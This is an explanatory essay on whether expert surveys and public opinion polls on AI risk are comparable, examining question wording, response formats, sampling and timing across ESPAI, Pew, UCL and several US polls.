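# Do expert and public surveys of AI risk measure the same thing?

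## What it takes to compare two surveys

Most of what researchers know about how people judge AI risk comes from two kinds of survey. Expert surveys go to specialists, usually published AI researchers, and often collect numerical forecasts. Public opinion polls go to the general population and mostly record attitudes, such as how worried people are or whether they expect AI to do more good than harm. Journalists and policymakers often compare the results and conclude that the two groups see AI risk differently.

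*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in which the median researcher gave a 5% probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. These figures don't by themselves show that the public is more worried than researchers, because the 5% is a probability and the 73% is a share of people.

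The same people, with the same beliefs, could produce different figures in an expert-style survey and an opinion poll. Suppose that 25 out of 100 people put the chance of extinction at 1%, 50 put it at 5% and 25 put it at 20%. An expert-style survey would report the median estimate, which is 5%. If everyone who put the chance at 5% or more also called themselves concerned, an opinion poll would report that 75% are concerned.

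The example assumes that concern begins at 5%, but real respondents may set the threshold anywhere. Answers to another ESPAI question show how much the result depends on that threshold. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and then to divide 100% of probability among possible long-run outcomes. Of these researchers, 57.8% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. Depending on where concern begins, a pollster might have found 58%, 38% or 10% of them concerned. All three shares are below 73%, so a real difference between researchers and the public may well exist, but comparing the two headline figures can't establish it.

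### The parts of a survey

A *construct* is what a researcher wants a question to measure. How likely a person thinks extinction is and how much they worry about it are different constructs. The two probably rise and fall together, but worry also depends on how bad the outcome would be, how soon it might come and how much the person worries in general. Grace and colleagues, for example, asked researchers to rate how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserve. A scenario might get a high rating because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and they note that their results cannot separate these reasons.

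An *item* is one survey question with its answer options. The *instrument* is the whole questionnaire, including any introduction, the definitions and the order of the questions. Two surveys can share an item word for word and still use different instruments, for example if one places the item after ten questions about disasters.

The *response format* is the form an answer must take. ESPAI respondents estimated the probability of extinction as a number, while Quinnipiac's respondents picked one of four levels of concern, from "very concerned" to "not concerned at all". A respondent who thought the chance was exactly 5% could not report that figure in Quinnipiac's survey, and one who felt strong dread but had no number in mind would struggle to express it in ESPAI.

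The remaining terms concern who answers. A *sampling frame* is the list or source from which a survey draws its respondents. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, unlike in an opt-in panel, which anyone may join. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes two Pew Research Center surveys from 2024 that illustrate both terms. For the public survey, Pew drew 5,410 adults from a panel that it recruits by random sampling of residential addresses, and weighted their answers to match the US population. For the expert survey, Pew compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI-related conferences, and 1,013 people living in the United States responded.

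No census of AI experts exists to weight a sample of them against, so Pew left the expert answers unweighted and states that they represent only the experts who responded. ESPAI has a similar limit. It invited people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% of them took part.

### Four sources of a reported gap

Smith (2011), in *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, extends the study of error from single surveys to comparisons between them. He uses the term "comparison error" for the error that arises when the errors in two surveys differ. Surveys can differ in who collected the data, when, and from which population, and as a rule of thumb, Smith considers comparability more doubtful as any of these differences grows. ESPAI 2023 and the Quinnipiac poll differ on all three. It is useful to sort the possible causes of a gap between expert and public surveys of AI under four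 headings: belief, instrument, sample and date.

*Belief* is the part of the gap between the two groups that most readers have in mind. It is the difference that remains when both groups answer the same item and understand it the same way.

*Instrument* covers every effect that changing the questionnaire has on one group's answers, and these effects can be very large. In the 2008 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 25.4% of respondents wanted more government spending on "welfare" and 70.2% wanted more on "assistance to the poor", a difference of 45 points within one population. Smith points out that both figures could be correct, since the two phrases may bring to mind related but different things, each with its own true level of support. He compares this to the boiling point of water, which is 212°F at sea level and 202°F in Denver, even when both thermometers are accurate.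 The 5% and the 73% may likewise be accurate measurements of different things.

The *sample* is the group of people who answered. Among the experts in Pew's survey, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. The overall expert figure was 56%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the respondents were men. If the sample had been half women, and men and women had each answered the same way, the overall figure would have been about 50%. Answers also varied by employer. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. A survey that recruits at industry events could therefore report a different "expert opinion" from one that recruits at academic conferences.

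*Date* matters because some opinions about AI can change quickly. In the 2022 round of ESPAI, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 round, fourteen months later, the year was 2047, but the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. Quinnipiac's poll came nearly three years after the 2023 survey and followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. The researchers' median may have stayed at 5% until then, but their 2023 answers are not evidence that it did.

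### Dividing a gap into parts

Suppose that 40% of experts agree with item A, that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. In a separate poll, 70% of the public agree with item B, that they are concerned AI might cause one. Setting aside differences in sample and date for now, the aim is to learn how much of the 30-point gap comes from different beliefs and how much from the different questions.

Comparing the two surveys requires knowing how each group would have answered the other group's item, which neither survey shows. The table uses invented values for those two missing answers.

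| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 40% (observed) | 65% (never asked) |
| Public | 50% (never asked) | 70% (observed) |

One way to get from the experts' 40% on item A to the public's 70% on item B is to change the group first and then the item. The public would score 50% on item A, 10 points above the experts, and moving them to item B would add another 20. In this order, 10 points of the gap come from a difference in belief and 20 from the change of item.

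It is equally legitimate to change the item first. Moving the experts from item A to item B takes them from 40% to 65%, an instrument effect of 25 points. The public's 70% on item B is then only 5 points higher. The same 30-point gap now consists of 5 points of belief and 25 of instrument. Writing E for experts and P for the public, the two routes are:

- P(B) − E(A) = [P(A) − E(A)] + [P(B) − P(A)] = 10 + 20
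- P(B) − E(A) = [P(B) − E(B)] + [E(B) − E(A)] = 5 + 25

Both sums are correct. They differ because switching items changes the experts' score by 25 points and the public's by 20. If experts scored 60% on item B instead of 65%, the switch would change both groups' scores by 20 points, and both sums would attribute 10 points to belief and 20 to the instrument.

There is no particular reason to expect that switching items will shift both groups by the same amount. If people say yes to an item when their alarm exceeds its threshold, and item B has a lower threshold than item A, then switching from A to B adds the people whose alarm lies between the two thresholds. In the table, that is 25 in every 100 experts but only 20 in every 100 members of the public. The size of the gap between the groups therefore depends on the item, and a report of the difference in belief between experts and the public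 is incomplete unless it names the item used.

The arithmetic above used cells that a real comparison lacks. When experts answer only item A and the public answers only item B, the public's score on A could in principle be anything from 0% to 100%. The belief part of the gap, measured on item A, could then be anything from −40 to +60 points. If only 30% of the public would say yes to item A, the public is 10 points less alarmed than the experts on that item, but an instrument effect of 40 points makes the public appear 30 points more alarmed. Larger samples would make the experts' 40% and the public's 70% more precise, but they would not fill in the missing cells.

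Vannieuwenhuyze, Loosveldt and Molenberghs (2010), in *A Method for Evaluating Mode Effects in Mixed-Mode Surveys*, work through the same problem in another setting. In a mixed-mode survey, some people answer online and others by telephone or face to face, often by their own choice. The people who choose mode *a* may differ from those who choose mode *b* (a selection effect), and the mode may itself change what a person answers (a measurement effect). With Y*a* for the answer a person gives in mode *a* and M for the mode they choose, the two effects on the share giving a certain answer *j* are:

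- selection effect = P(Y*a* = *j*, given M = *a*) − P(Y*a* = *j*, given M = *b*)
- measurement effect = P(Y*b* = *j*, given M = *b*) − P(Y*a* = *j*, given M = *b*)

The last term in both lines is the share of mode-*b* people who would have given answer *j* in mode *a*. The survey does not measure this share, and without it the two effects are, in the paper's words, "completely confounded". If we replace the modes with items, and the two sets of respondents with experts and the public, the missing term is an empty cell in the table above.

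Researchers often match respondents on age, gender and education and treat any remaining difference as an effect of the survey mode. This works only if those characteristics are closely related to the opinion being studied, an assumption that Vannieuwenhuyze and colleagues say "can hardly be supported". The assumption would be even weaker for AI experts, because what distinguishes them is their knowledge of AI.

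Their own solution is to collect a comparison sample in which everybody uses mode *a*. They illustrate it with Dutch data from the European Social Survey, where one sample of 878 people could choose between web, telephone and a personal interview, while a parallel sample of 2,674 had only the personal interview. The equivalent for AI surveys is to give the experts' item to a random part of the public sample, which fills one cell and yields one of the two splits. Giving the public's item to some of the experts fills the other cell, and researchers can then check whether the two splits agree.

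Differences in sample and date require further comparisons of the same kind. To isolate the effect of date in the opening pair, someone would have to ask comparable researchers the 2023 extinction question in September 2026. To isolate the effect of the sample, someone would have to ask experts from a different sampling frame that question in the same month.

### An influential summary

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is often cited on the gap between expert and public views of AI. The public opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* concludes that AI experts and the US public "disagree on nearly everything about AI's future", except that both expect harm to elections and personal relationships. Its main example is AI's effect on how people do their jobs, which 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect to be positive.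 The corresponding figures are 69% and 21% for the economy, and 84% and 44% for medical care.

These figures come from Pew's 2024 surveys, in which both groups answered the same items within about three months of each other. That removes most of the instrument and date problems, but the sample problem remains. The phrase "nearly everything" is harder to defend. It fits Pew's items on positive impact, but the groups barely differ on other items in the same surveys. McClain and colleagues found that 55% of the public and 57% of experts want more control over how AI is used in their lives. Similar shares of each group were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (66% of the public and 70% of experts) and about biased decisions (55% of both groups).

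Press coverage can put back the mismatch that Pew had removed. The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026) set the 10% of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life against the 56% of experts who expect a positive impact on the country. Those are two different items. Here, unusually, all four cells are available, because Pew put both items to both groups in 2024:

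| | Positive impact on the US | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56% | 47% |
| Public | 17% | 11% |

Pew's 2024 figure for the excited share of the public is 11%. The one-point difference probably reflects a later poll, since Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) updated these trends in June 2025. With the 2024 figure, the gap between the mismatched items is 45 points. Measured on the impact item, the two groups differ by 39 points, and the switch of item adds the other 6. Measured on the excitement item, they differ by 36, and the switch adds 9. Most of the gap is therefore a difference between the two groups of respondents, and the mismatch had only a small effect. Some of the gap may still be due to sampling, because the expert figure depends heavily on the balance of men and women.

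The chapter's second source is a pair of surveys by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025). In July 2025, the center asked American adults the same questions about human capacities that it had asked experts six months earlier. It cautions that rapid change in AI over those months might explain some of the differences in their answers. The samples differ by country as well as by expertise, since Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* describes the experts as just over 300 "global technology experts".

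The third source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a forecasting project, and here the chapter contains an error. According to one of its highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The chapter's body gives the expert median as 18%, as does *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The highlight therefore shows a gap of 70 points when the actual gap is 8. None of the four sources covers an error like this, and the only protection is to check a summary against the study behind it.

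The chapter compares experts and the public without using ESPAI or any item on human extinction. Its finding that experts are more optimistic therefore has little bearing on whether they consider catastrophe less likely than the public does. Someone can be optimistic about AI and still estimate a substantial risk. In the 2023 ESPAI, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

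## What surveys of AI experts ask

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016. The latest round was in 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the answers in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, Grace explains that the team keeps the questions almost identical so that it can track changes in opinion. The 2023 round had the most respondents, 2,778, and its questionnaire is a good guide to the whole series.

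### One outcome, three wordings

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of something causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a deadline:

- The *general* version names "future AI advances" as the cause. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.
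- The *loss-of-control* version names "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Its 661 respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%.
- The *100-year* version is the general one with the words "within the next 100 years" added. Its 655 respondents gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities. In the general version, the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points. A journalist could correctly report the same answers as "5%" (the median) or "16%" (the mean).

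People who saw the loss-of-control version gave higher probabilities than people who saw the general version. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. The versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should hold the same views, and the 3.2-point difference between their means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general version and 10% for the loss-of-control version. Perhaps describing how a catastrophe would happen makes it easier to imagine.

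The answers differed less than the doubling of the median suggests. In the loss-of-control version, 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. In the other two versions, the share was below half but at least 41%. Because many people answer in round numbers, a few more answers of 10% or above can raise the median from 5% to 10%.

The mean was only 1.8 points lower in the version with a deadline than in the general version, a gap that could easily be chance. Either researchers think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or many answer without paying much attention to the time span.

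All three versions combine extinction with disempowerment. AI Impacts chose this broad wording to include scenarios that would effectively end humanity's future even if some people survived. It concedes that the probability of literal extinction is therefore unknown, and that some respondents mentioned other kinds of catastrophe in written comments. A respondent who answered 5% might put literal extinction at 4% or at 0.1%, so headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" overstate what respondents were asked to estimate.

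### The question that assumes advanced AI

The general version doesn't specify how capable the AI would be, but ESPAI's item on long-run outcomes assumes "high-level machine intelligence", the stage when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The item's worst answer option is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Nearly everyone answered this item (2,704 people), and the median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%. The mean was only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question. One would expect a higher mean here, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, and the item assumes that the machines exist, which removes the possibility that nobody ever builds them. The answer format may explain the difference. Respondents who have to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes can give 50%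 to catastrophe only by giving less to the others, but they don't have to make that trade-off when asked about extinction alone.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the survey's questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and in particular that some told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence. The three extinction questions don't include that assumption. A fourth item does, but it had the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. The broader complaint, that asking about extinction at all suggests it is a serious possibility, is harder to test, though half of the respondents rated everyday risks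 such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

### How far the 5% represents AI researchers

Dietterich's refusal also illustrates a sampling problem, because people who reject a survey's premise may not answer it. To limit this, AI Impacts described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and offered most participants $50. Among people who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least concerned 5% had dropped out, and the least concerned 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median answer to that question would still be 5%.

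That calculation doesn't cover the 85% who never responded to the invitation, and the evidence about them is indirect. ESPAI asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Those who chose "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. A surplus of committed safety advocates therefore can't explain the figure.

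Some of the probabilities come from people who were considering the matter for almost the first time, since the example given for "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this". In the introduction to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warned that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for "current best guesses". For at least part of the sample, 5% is a guess made during a 15-minute questionnaire rather than a settled belief.

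AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that researchers' median guess at the probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. It also mentions a survey by Zhang and colleagues that found 2% with a similar but not identical question. The stable ESPAI figure shows that similar samples give similar answers to the same question, but not that researchers would answer 5% to any reasonable question about AI catastrophe.

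### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 researchers, a larger sample than ESPAI 2023's. The paper came out in March 2026, but the team collected the answers in June and July 2024, less than a year after ESPAI 2023.

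O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Of the 3,718 who wrote something, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). They present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive in the media and in policy.

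ESPAI's median probability of 5% is compatible with existential risk's 3% share of top worries in the UCL survey, so the second result does not refute the first. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is nearly certain that AI will spread false information during elections would answer "5%" in ESPAI and might write "misinformation" in the UCL survey. If every researcher answered this way, the median probability would be 5% and the share naming existential risk would be zero. Conversely, researchers who all put extinction at 1% might all name it as their greatest worry, because nothing else would be as bad.

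ESPAI respondents, who gave extinction a median probability of 5%, also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve. They ranked a more ordinary harm highest, the spread of false information, which 86% said deserves substantial or extreme concern.

The format of the UCL question also keeps every figure low. Each person could name one main worry, and the answers fell into about fifty categories, so even the most common worry reached only about 11%. Existential risk got roughly a third as many mentions. Its share also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers, since they counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate categories.

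Anyone who ranked dangers by probability times harm would probably put a 5% chance of human extinction above misinformation, however likely misinformation is. If most researchers hold the view that ESPAI attributes to them, most of them don't rank their worries this way. They may take "worries you" to mean what is on their mind, or what they already see happening. Or the 5% may be a number they give when asked and rarely think about otherwise. Deciding between these explanations would require asking the same people both questions, which neither survey did.

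O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. But in the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, although the questionnaire did not define the term. Only 5% of those who considered AGI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Many researchers evidently expect very capable AI but worry first about something else, so their top worry is a poor guide to how powerful they think AI will become.

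### Borrowed questions about risks and benefits

The UCL team took some of its questions from existing British polls so that it could compare researchers with the public. These included 2023 polls of the public by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, and by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. Reusing questions in this way provides matched items without the cost of a new public survey.

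Researchers and the public differ widely on AI's benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public in the ONS survey. 9% of researchers and 28% of the public think the risks are greater. Fewer than 1% of researchers agreed that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, while 36% of the public saw no such impact.

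The public and researchers agree much more on harms. Both groups' top three choices from the same list of negative impacts were disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, and the researchers' was less social interaction. The two groups may still differ on how likely or serious they consider these harms, because the question only covers which impacts AI could have.

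The wording may be the same, but the surveys differ in other ways. The public samples were British, whereas the researchers worked in 92 countries and only 11% of them were in the UK. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest on the major issues, so nationality is a less likely explanation for differences between the public's and researchers' answers. The surveys were also run at different times, and the questions appeared in different questionnaires. The team warns that researchers probably understand the terms more technically than the public does.

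Researchers are also more willing than the public to give an opinion, and the published figures allow a rough correction for this. Asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry said yes, compared with 37% of the British public in a 2023 poll. But 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the gap almost disappears, with about 49% of the public, 49% of academics and 45% of researchers in industry in favour.

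The same correction leaves most of the gap on risks and benefits in place. About 15% of the public and 4% of researchers gave neither of the two answers reported above. Without them, 91% of researchers and 67% of the public think the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, a difference of 24 points instead of 30. This calculation assumes that the undecided would have split like everyone else, which may be wrong. Still, it suggests that borrowed data can support the finding that researchers are more positive about AI in general, but that small differences are not very reliable.

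O'Donovan and colleagues compare researchers' answers to the closed questions with public polls, but they give no public answers to the open question about people's greatest worry. The most quoted result, that 3.4% of researchers mentioned existential risk, comes from that open question. It therefore isn't evidence of a gap between researchers and the public, who might mention existential risk just as rarely if asked the same question.

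### Should surveys ask for probabilities?

The UCL team chose an open question because it objects to ESPAI's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking AI researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future. They think this hides the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science and excludes other ways of framing risk. They also point out that the organisation behind ESPAI focuses on existential risk.

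I find part of this persuasive only as a criticism of how people report the results.

The median hides how widely ESPAI's answers vary. On the question about long-run effects, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Answers to an open question can cover a wide range of topics, but they don't show how likely respondents think each outcome is. Someone who wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" might consider that outcome 1% or 90% likely.

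The point about privileged access is stronger, and Grace and colleagues accept much of it. They write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that the effects of wording are a reason to doubt the accuracy of the answers. For example, respondents gave a higher probability when asked the narrower question about loss of control. If a few words can move the median from 5% to 10%, nobody should base a decision on the difference between the two.

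AI Impacts gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be reassuring if true, but even rough guesses are enough to disprove it. Second, governments have to rely on guesses about the future, because any decision to speed up or regulate a technology assumes something about its dangers. AI Impacts would rather have the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of a few officials.

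The argument from disproof is stronger than the argument from policy because it requires only that many researchers take the risk seriously, whatever exact probabilities they give. The argument from policy also requires their guesses to contain real information about the future, which ESPAI can't demonstrate. AI Impacts itself recommends treating these guesses as rough estimates that need more careful analysis.

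Some critics suspect that people enter "5%" when they just mean a tiny chance. AI Impacts replies that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. It adds that many respondents gave 10% or more, and they can hardly all have been trying to express a tiny chance.

Probabilities are also more useful for comparing groups. The share of people who name extinction as their top worry depends on what else they worry about, so a wave of AI-driven layoffs could lower that share without changing anyone's view of extinction. A stated probability of extinction doesn't depend on other worries in this way.

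### Smaller surveys with other questions

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree so much about existential risk. Field found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central concepts of AI safety. 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

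The 78% concerns what researchers ought to do, not how likely experts think a catastrophe is or how worried they are. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could agree because even a small chance deserves attention, while someone who puts it at 20% could disagree because they consider it a problem for governments. The figure is compatible with both the 5% and the 3.4%, and a writer could make experts look alarmed or relaxed by choosing which of the three to report.

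A 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, asked whether it was "plausible" that AI could cause a catastrophe. As with "concerned", respondents can set their own threshold for "plausible", so the share who agree is a poor measure of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

The highest probabilities come from people who work on the risk itself. In February 2026, 59 attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and existential risk, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The closest ESPAI item, the 100-year version, had a median of 5%. The surveys were more than two years apart, and the summit item doesn't name AI as the cause, so its figure may include other dangers. But differences in wording within ESPAI moved the median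 by only five points, so most of the 20-point gap probably reflects who answered.

### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI defines experts by where they have recently published. Rounds before 2023 used only two of the six venues included that year, and Grace and colleagues found that adding the other four made no notable difference to opinions. The choice of conferences therefore seems to matter little within mainstream AI research.

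The UCL survey sampled a broader group. O'Donovan and colleagues collected the names of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of the preprint repository arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This group included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. Three-quarters of respondents said their job mostly involves AI. The broader sample could therefore explain some of the difference between the two surveys, though the difference in questions is far more obvious.

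Their response rates also need careful interpretation. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the survey. The final analysis covers only 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invited, because the team excluded unfinished surveys and those without a recorded consent. ESPAI's 15% includes everyone who gave any answer, and 14% reached the end. By either measure, ESPAI had a higher response rate, though the UCL survey had more respondents. The UCL team offered no payment, so its respondents may have had a stronger interest in the subject.

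Other surveys have recruited from AAAI's members or, in Pew's case, from conference programmes. Women are a small minority in both large samples. They made up 18% of UCL's respondents, and women invited to ESPAI were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part. This matters because women in ESPAI expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, and women in the UCL survey were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%).

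Safety specialists have spent more time on the question than most conference authors, but many of them took up the work because they already thought the danger was serious. Their 25% figure is therefore not enough to tell whether studying the subject raises people's estimates or whether people with high estimates choose to study it. If a report says only "experts", readers can't tell which of these groups answered.

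| Survey item | Respondents | AI named | Outcome | Time span | Answer format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023, general | 1,321 conference and journal authors | Future AI advances | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Probability | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| ESPAI 2023, loss of control | 661 from the same sample | Advanced AI that humans can't control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Probability | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
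| ESPAI 2023, 100-year | 655 from the same sample | Future AI advances | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | Probability | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| ESPAI 2023, long-run effects | 2,704 from the same sample | High-level machine intelligence, assumed to exist | Extremely bad, such as extinction | Long run | Division of 100% | Median 5%, mean 9% |
| UCL, 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI preprints | AI | Whatever worries the respondent most | None | Open text | 3.4% named existential risk |
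| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | None | Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | None | Agreement | 78% agreed |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 59 summit attendees | None | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Probability | Median 25%, mean 34% |

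## What polls of the public ask

Researchers answer nearly the same questions in every round of ESPAI, but public polls on AI have no common questionnaire. Universities, broadcasters, newspapers and campaign groups commission polls and write their own questions, so two polls from the same month can give very different figures. The poll results most often compared with expert forecasts are about people's general attitude to AI, the pace of its development, and the danger that it will destroy humanity.

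### General attitudes

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, published by Our World in Data, Roser (2026) reported that five American surveys with probability samples all found more negative than positive views of AI, though the margin varied widely. In June 2026, Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% chose the middle option. In March, Quinnipiac had asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, with no middle option, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey and by 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

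The negative shares are nearly equal, while the positive shares differ by 25 points. It looks as if most people who choose the middle option would otherwise answer positively. But the questions also differ in substance, since someone who expects AI to do more good than harm may still feel more concerned than excited. Isolating the effect of the middle option would require an experiment that offers it to a random half of respondents.

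Quinnipiac's March poll also asked about concern and excitement separately. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. On Pew's question, these people have to choose the stronger feeling or the middle option, which is one reason so few Americans appear excited in its results.

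Comparisons between two questions are more reliable when the same people answer both. YouGov (2025) asked Americans in August 2025 how they felt about AI and whether its benefits for society outweighed its drawbacks. In October, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked what effect AI would have on respondents' own lives and then on humanity as a whole.

| Poll | Question | Negative | Middle | Positive | Don't know or not sure |
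|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2025 | Feelings about AI | 38% | 33% | 24% | 3% |
| YouGov, August 2025 | Benefits and drawbacks for society | 36% | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Effect on your life | 32% | 34% | 17% | 17% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Effect on humanity | 47% | 29% | 10% | 13% |

In the August survey, the two questions produced almost the same positive and negative shares, but far more people answered "don't know" to the second. Most people can report a feeling about AI, even a neutral one, but many have no view on whether it benefits society. The October survey's questions differed only in their subject, and the negative share was 15 points higher for humanity than for people's own lives. Quinnipiac's item is about day-to-day life, so the result might have been more negative if it had mentioned humanity instead.

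Whoever reports the results can also count the middle option with either side. In YouGov's August survey, 45% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its drawbacks, and 56% thought that its drawbacks outweighed or equalled its benefits. Both figures include the 20% who chose the middle option. O'Donovan and colleagues counted the middle option as favourable when they compared researchers with the British public.

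Answers to an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters also depended on the question. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits, but only 46% had a negative view of AI. Fewer people may report concern when they choose from a list of feelings. When YouGov (2026) let people tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI, 47% ticked "concerned". About a week earlier, Quinnipiac had asked directly how concerned people were and found that 80% were concerned. Someone mildly concerned could say so on Quinnipiac's scale, but might tick only "cautious" on YouGov's list.

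Negative answers outnumber positive ones in all these polls, and wording alone is unlikely to explain the public's negative view. The polls are much weaker evidence for any particular ratio. Even trends depend on the questions used. Roser notes that negative answers to Pew's question outnumbered positive ones by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. But in 2021, Pew began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Gallup (2026), which tracks attitudes with different questions, found that Americans' views of AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years.

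### The pace of development

In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) collected five polls for Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy. The share of respondents who thought AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop, ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
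| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | What AI companies should do | 77% stop or slow down |
| The Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Whether the use of AI in the US is moving too quickly | 59% too quickly |
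| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do | 55% stop or slow down |

The highest and lowest figures come from the two polls that asked what companies should do, conducted about a week apart. Both offered four options: stop, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster. Quinnipiac added the condition "until their safety can be evaluated" to the first two options, while CBS News added no condition.

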